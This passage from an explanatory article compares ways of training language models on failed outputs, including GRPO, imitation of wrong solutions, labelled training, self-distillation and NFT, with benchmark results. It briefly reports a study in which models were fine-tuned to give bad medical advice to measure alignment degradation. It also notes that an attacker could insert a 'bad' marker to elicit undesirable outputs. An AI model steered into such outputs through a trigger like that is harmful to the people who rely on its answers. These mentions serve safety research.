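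Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On three broader alignment tests, the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by an average of about 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model, which had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection.

More refusals explain only part of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests. When the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

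This is not an example of positive-only training, although the title and much of the discussion present it as reinforcing good behaviour. The grading criteria for each conversation described both what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the method only as reinforcement learning, but the usual forms of reinforcement learning penalise below-average responses, so this training probably did too.

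The rewards mattered. When the researchers kept the same conversations but graded the responses for general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten main tests. None of their comparisons tested whether the penalties mattered too, which would have required keeping the criteria for beneficial traits but dropping the below-average responses from the update.

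## Can a model learn from failures without penalties?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards failed outputs, while GRPO makes them less likely. Researchers have also tried training models to imitate failures, labelling failures, correcting them, and using them to calculate what good outputs look like. Some of these methods contain a penalty, which can be seen by working out how they change the model's probabilities.

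### Imitating failed reasoning

A model can improve by imitating wrong answers as if they were right. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 correct solutions from an open set of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, and another copy on 19,000 wrong solutions to the same problems. The scores are in percent:

| Solutions imitated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
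|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Wrong | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Correct | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the improvement that correct ones did.

The gap was smaller still in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* by Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026). They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several student models, those trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. They also got better at the training problems, for which they had seen only wrong answers. One 4-billion-parameter student improved by 21.5 percentage points on these problems, compared with 23.3 for its counterpart trained on correct answers.

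Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learn how to reason step by step rather than particular facts. In another experiment, training on a few hundred problems that a student could already solve helped about as much as training on 3,000 random ones.

Most of the reasoning in a failed solution may also be sound. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) had two language models check the intermediate steps of 10,000 wrong rollouts from each of its datasets and reports that most steps were correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can be better training data than human-written solutions, partly because they are closer to what the model being trained would write.

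These results depend on where the failures come from. In Yang and Yu's experiments, another model wrote the solutions, and its failed attempts contained a way of reasoning that the students had not yet learned. A model's own failures contain no such new reasoning. Averaged over fresh rollouts, imitating them is the exact reverse of penalising them, so it lowers the success rate. This fits Xu and Fang's finding that POPO did worse when it also rewarded the model's own wrong rollouts.

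Tian and colleagues found that training on failed reasoning could have a large advantage on unfamiliar tests. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a stronger model's mathematics solutions, correct and wrong solutions led to the same average mathematics score, 53.5. On tests of general reasoning, however, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 66.2, while the one trained on correct solutions scored 51.4. But many of the solutions labelled wrong may have been right. When a language model sorted their errors by type, it put 2,599 of 3,660 in a category called "Evaluation System", which might mean that the grader was at fault.

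They also tried training on correct and wrong solutions together, giving more weight to examples the model was slow to learn. This raised the mathematics score to 55.2 and the general reasoning score to 67.3. The weights are always positive and don't depend on whether a solution is correct, so this method uses failures without penalising them or needing to identify them.

### When only some steps are wrong

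If most steps in a failed solution are sound, penalising all of them discourages good reasoning. Yang and colleagues therefore split each failed solution into steps and had two models judge every step. A step counted as correct only if both models rated it correct. A step that followed an error could still count as correct if it fixed the error or began a new approach.

Training then multiplies the penalty on correct steps by a number β between −1 and 1. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, so each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The incorrect steps in a wrong solution keep that penalty. The correct steps get the same penalty if β is 1, no update from the reward if β is 0, and a small reward of +0.125 if β is −0.5.

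This method reduces the penalties but still penalises the steps that deserve it. Yang and colleagues report that it beat their other methods on AIME. In the same comparison, imitating correct solutions alone lowered the starting model's AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, and every method that used penalties did better than that. The starting model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so it had less to gain from more examples.

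### Labelling good and bad outputs

A model that imitates failures also learns the mistakes in them. Labelled training, also called conditional training, tries to avoid this by marking each example as good or bad. The model learns to write good text after the marker "good" and bad text after "bad". When people use the model, the software supplies the "good" marker.

If a model fits the labelled answers to a problem perfectly, then when asked for a good answer, it responds exactly as if it had learned from the correct answers alone. In this ideal case, the labelled failures don't improve its good answers to that problem. Any benefit has to come from what the model learns about other problems, such as general knowledge in the bad examples or features that separate bad text from good.

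In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with filtering, which discards bad text, and with unlikelihood training, which penalises it. Labelling gave the best trade-off between avoiding bad text and keeping the model's abilities. It reduced undesirable outputs by up to a factor of ten, including under hostile prompts. Pretraining is a favourable case for labelling, because text that contains something objectionable can still teach a model a lot about language and the world. Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 method that applies the same idea to later training by adding a prefix that indicates whether an attempt succeeded.

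Labelled training contains no hidden penalty. Every update makes an example more probable after its own marker, "good" or "bad", and wrong answers disappear from the "good" outputs only because the model never sees them after the "good" marker. But the model can still produce bad outputs when given the "bad" marker, which is a weakness if an attacker can insert that marker or imitate its effect.

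Developers can add a penalty when the model generates text by favouring tokens that are more likely after "good" than after "bad". Hamdan and Yuret's Likra used a similar subtraction to choose between answers.

### Imitating corrected answers

A marker indicates only that an attempt failed. Software often reports more, such as which line of a program crashed. Developers can show the model this feedback, let it try again and train it to imitate the attempts that succeed. The model learns to give the corrected answer straight away, without the feedback.

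Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, included this method in a comparison on competitive programming. They trained Qwen3-8B and also measured its average score on other tests, to check for forgetting:

| Training | Programming | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Imitating corrected answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
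| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Imitating corrected answers, which penalises nothing, did slightly better than GRPO. It needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of steps, and all of them came from the starting model.

Training on corrected answers can make a model worse even when the answers are right. Kim, Luo and colleagues (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME 2024 score changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the answers unaided, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them after being shown a correct solution.

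The answers written with the solution in view were about 2,000 tokens long instead of 12,000. In a related test, such answers contained about nine expressions of doubt each, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with 183 in unaided answers. A model that already knows the answer doesn't need to explore or check its work, so a student that imitates it learns to be confident without the knowledge that justified the confidence. This resembles the earlier problem of training a model to state birthdays it doesn't know.

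### Self-distillation and its hidden penalty

In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the most successful method in the programming table, the model first attempts a question. A copy of the model is then given the question and feedback, which may be an error message, a successful attempt from the same group or both. The copy calculates the probability of each token in the original attempt, without generating a corrected answer, and training moves the model towards those probabilities.

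In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback says not to include n. The mistake is the "+ 1" in `range(1, n + 1)`. Suppose the model gives the "+" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the informed copy gives them 20% and 80%. SDPO's advantage for a token v is

$$A(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid \text{question, feedback})}{\pi(v\mid \text{question})}$$

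This gives the "+" an advantage of log(0.2/0.9) ≈ −1.5 and the bracket log(0.8/0.1) ≈ +2.1.

So SDPO does penalise the mistake, although its loss only measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. Unlike GRPO, which would penalise every token of the failed program, SDPO leaves alone the tokens that the informed copy agrees with. It also raises the probability of a particular alternative, while under GRPO the model's existing probabilities determine what replaces the mistake.

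The feedback itself accounts for part of the gain. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages over each answer, so that every token in the answer got the same one. The model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use its feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It can also reproduce the problem with confident corrections. When Kim and colleagues used it for mathematics, with full solutions as feedback, AIME 2024 performance fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the informed copy was given only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning behind it.

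### Correcting failures and rewarding successes

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO learned quickly on chemistry questions but later collapsed. One cause was that SDPO also adjusted answers that were already right, pushing one good solution towards another. The informed copy also became less certain as training went on, so its guidance got worse.

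Their method, Sample-Routed Policy Optimization (SRPO), uses GRPO for correct rollouts and self-distillation for failed ones. It gives less weight to tokens about which the informed copy is uncertain. They tested it on four sets of science questions and one set of tool-use tasks. The scores are the averages of the best results within ten hours of training:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
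| None | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| GRPO | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| SDPO | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| SRPO | 74.2 | 77.4 |

GRPO normally penalises failures, but in SRPO's experiments it in effect only rewarded successes, and every penalty came from self-distillation. SRPO sends a failed rollout to GRPO only if the rollout has no feedback to learn from. The feedback in these experiments was a successful rollout from the same group, so a failure without feedback came from a group with no successes. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO makes no update on such a group.

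Li and colleagues replaced penalties on whole answers with corrections to particular tokens, and the model did better. They did not test SRPO on competition mathematics, where Kim and colleagues found self-distillation most harmful. SRPO's answers were longer than SDPO's, and the extra length may help preserve the checking and doubt that those problems need.

### Calculating the good answers from the bad ones

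Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) tries to learn from failures by ordinary imitation, without feedback or labels. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of good and bad ones. If r is the model's success rate on a problem, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}=r\,\pi^{+}+(1-r)\,\pi^{-}$$

Here π_old is the model that sampled the answers, π⁺ is the distribution of its correct answers and π⁻ the distribution of its wrong ones. In the earlier example with the answers "1/2", "0.5" and "2", r is 0.2:

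| | "1/2" | "0.5" | "2" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, π⁺ | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Wrong answers, π⁻ | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixture, 0.2 π⁺ + 0.8 π⁻ | 15% | 5% | 80% |

Anyone who knows the mixture, the success rate and the wrong answers can calculate the correct ones. NFT uses this to define an imaginary bad model in terms of the model in training, π_θ:

$$\pi_\theta^{-}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}-r\,\pi_\theta}{1-r}$$

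Training then makes the bad model imitate the failed answers. The bad model has no parameters of its own, so it can only change if π_θ changes. At the start, both π_θ and the bad model give "2" a probability of 80%. For the bad model's probability to rise to 90%, π_θ's must fall to (0.80 − 0.8 × 0.90)/0.2 = 40%, and for it to reach 100%, π_θ's must fall to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, imitating the failures this way turns π_θ into π⁺.

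The minus sign in front of π_θ is where the penalty comes back. For a failed answer y, the first update follows

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta^{-}(y)=-\frac{r}{1-r}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Making the failure more likely under the imaginary model lowers its probability under the real one. NFT's update can match GRPO's exactly when the answers are sampled from the current model. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time (r = 0.25), a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. NFT can also weight each problem by √((1−r)/r), which is 1.73 here. This raises the reward to 1.73 and the penalty to 0.58, the same as GRPO's advantages when two of eight answers are right.

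NFT does use penalties, but its derivation explains their size. When a model almost never succeeds, its wrong answers look like its answers in general and provide little information about the correct ones, so the penalty should be close to zero. Failures show clearly what to remove when the model nearly always succeeds.

The formula can make penalties too strong when rollouts are reused. If a problem has an 80% success rate and a token in a wrong answer has become 20% more likely, that token would get five times the weight that GRPO gives it. Chen and colleagues found that such heavy penalties worsened the results, so they capped the penalties.

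They trained two Qwen models on 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged the scores on six tests:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Positive-only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT roughly matched DAPO and beat positive-only training by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one. Entropy fell under positive-only training but rose under NFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning from failures matters more for larger models, though two models from the same family are weak evidence for that. Even for the larger model, positive-only training achieved nearly 80% of NFT's improvement.

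Learning from failures may not explain the whole gap between NFT and positive-only training. NFT also gave hard problems more weight, while positive-only training weighted all problems equally, and Chen and colleagues found that favouring hard problems improved results by itself.
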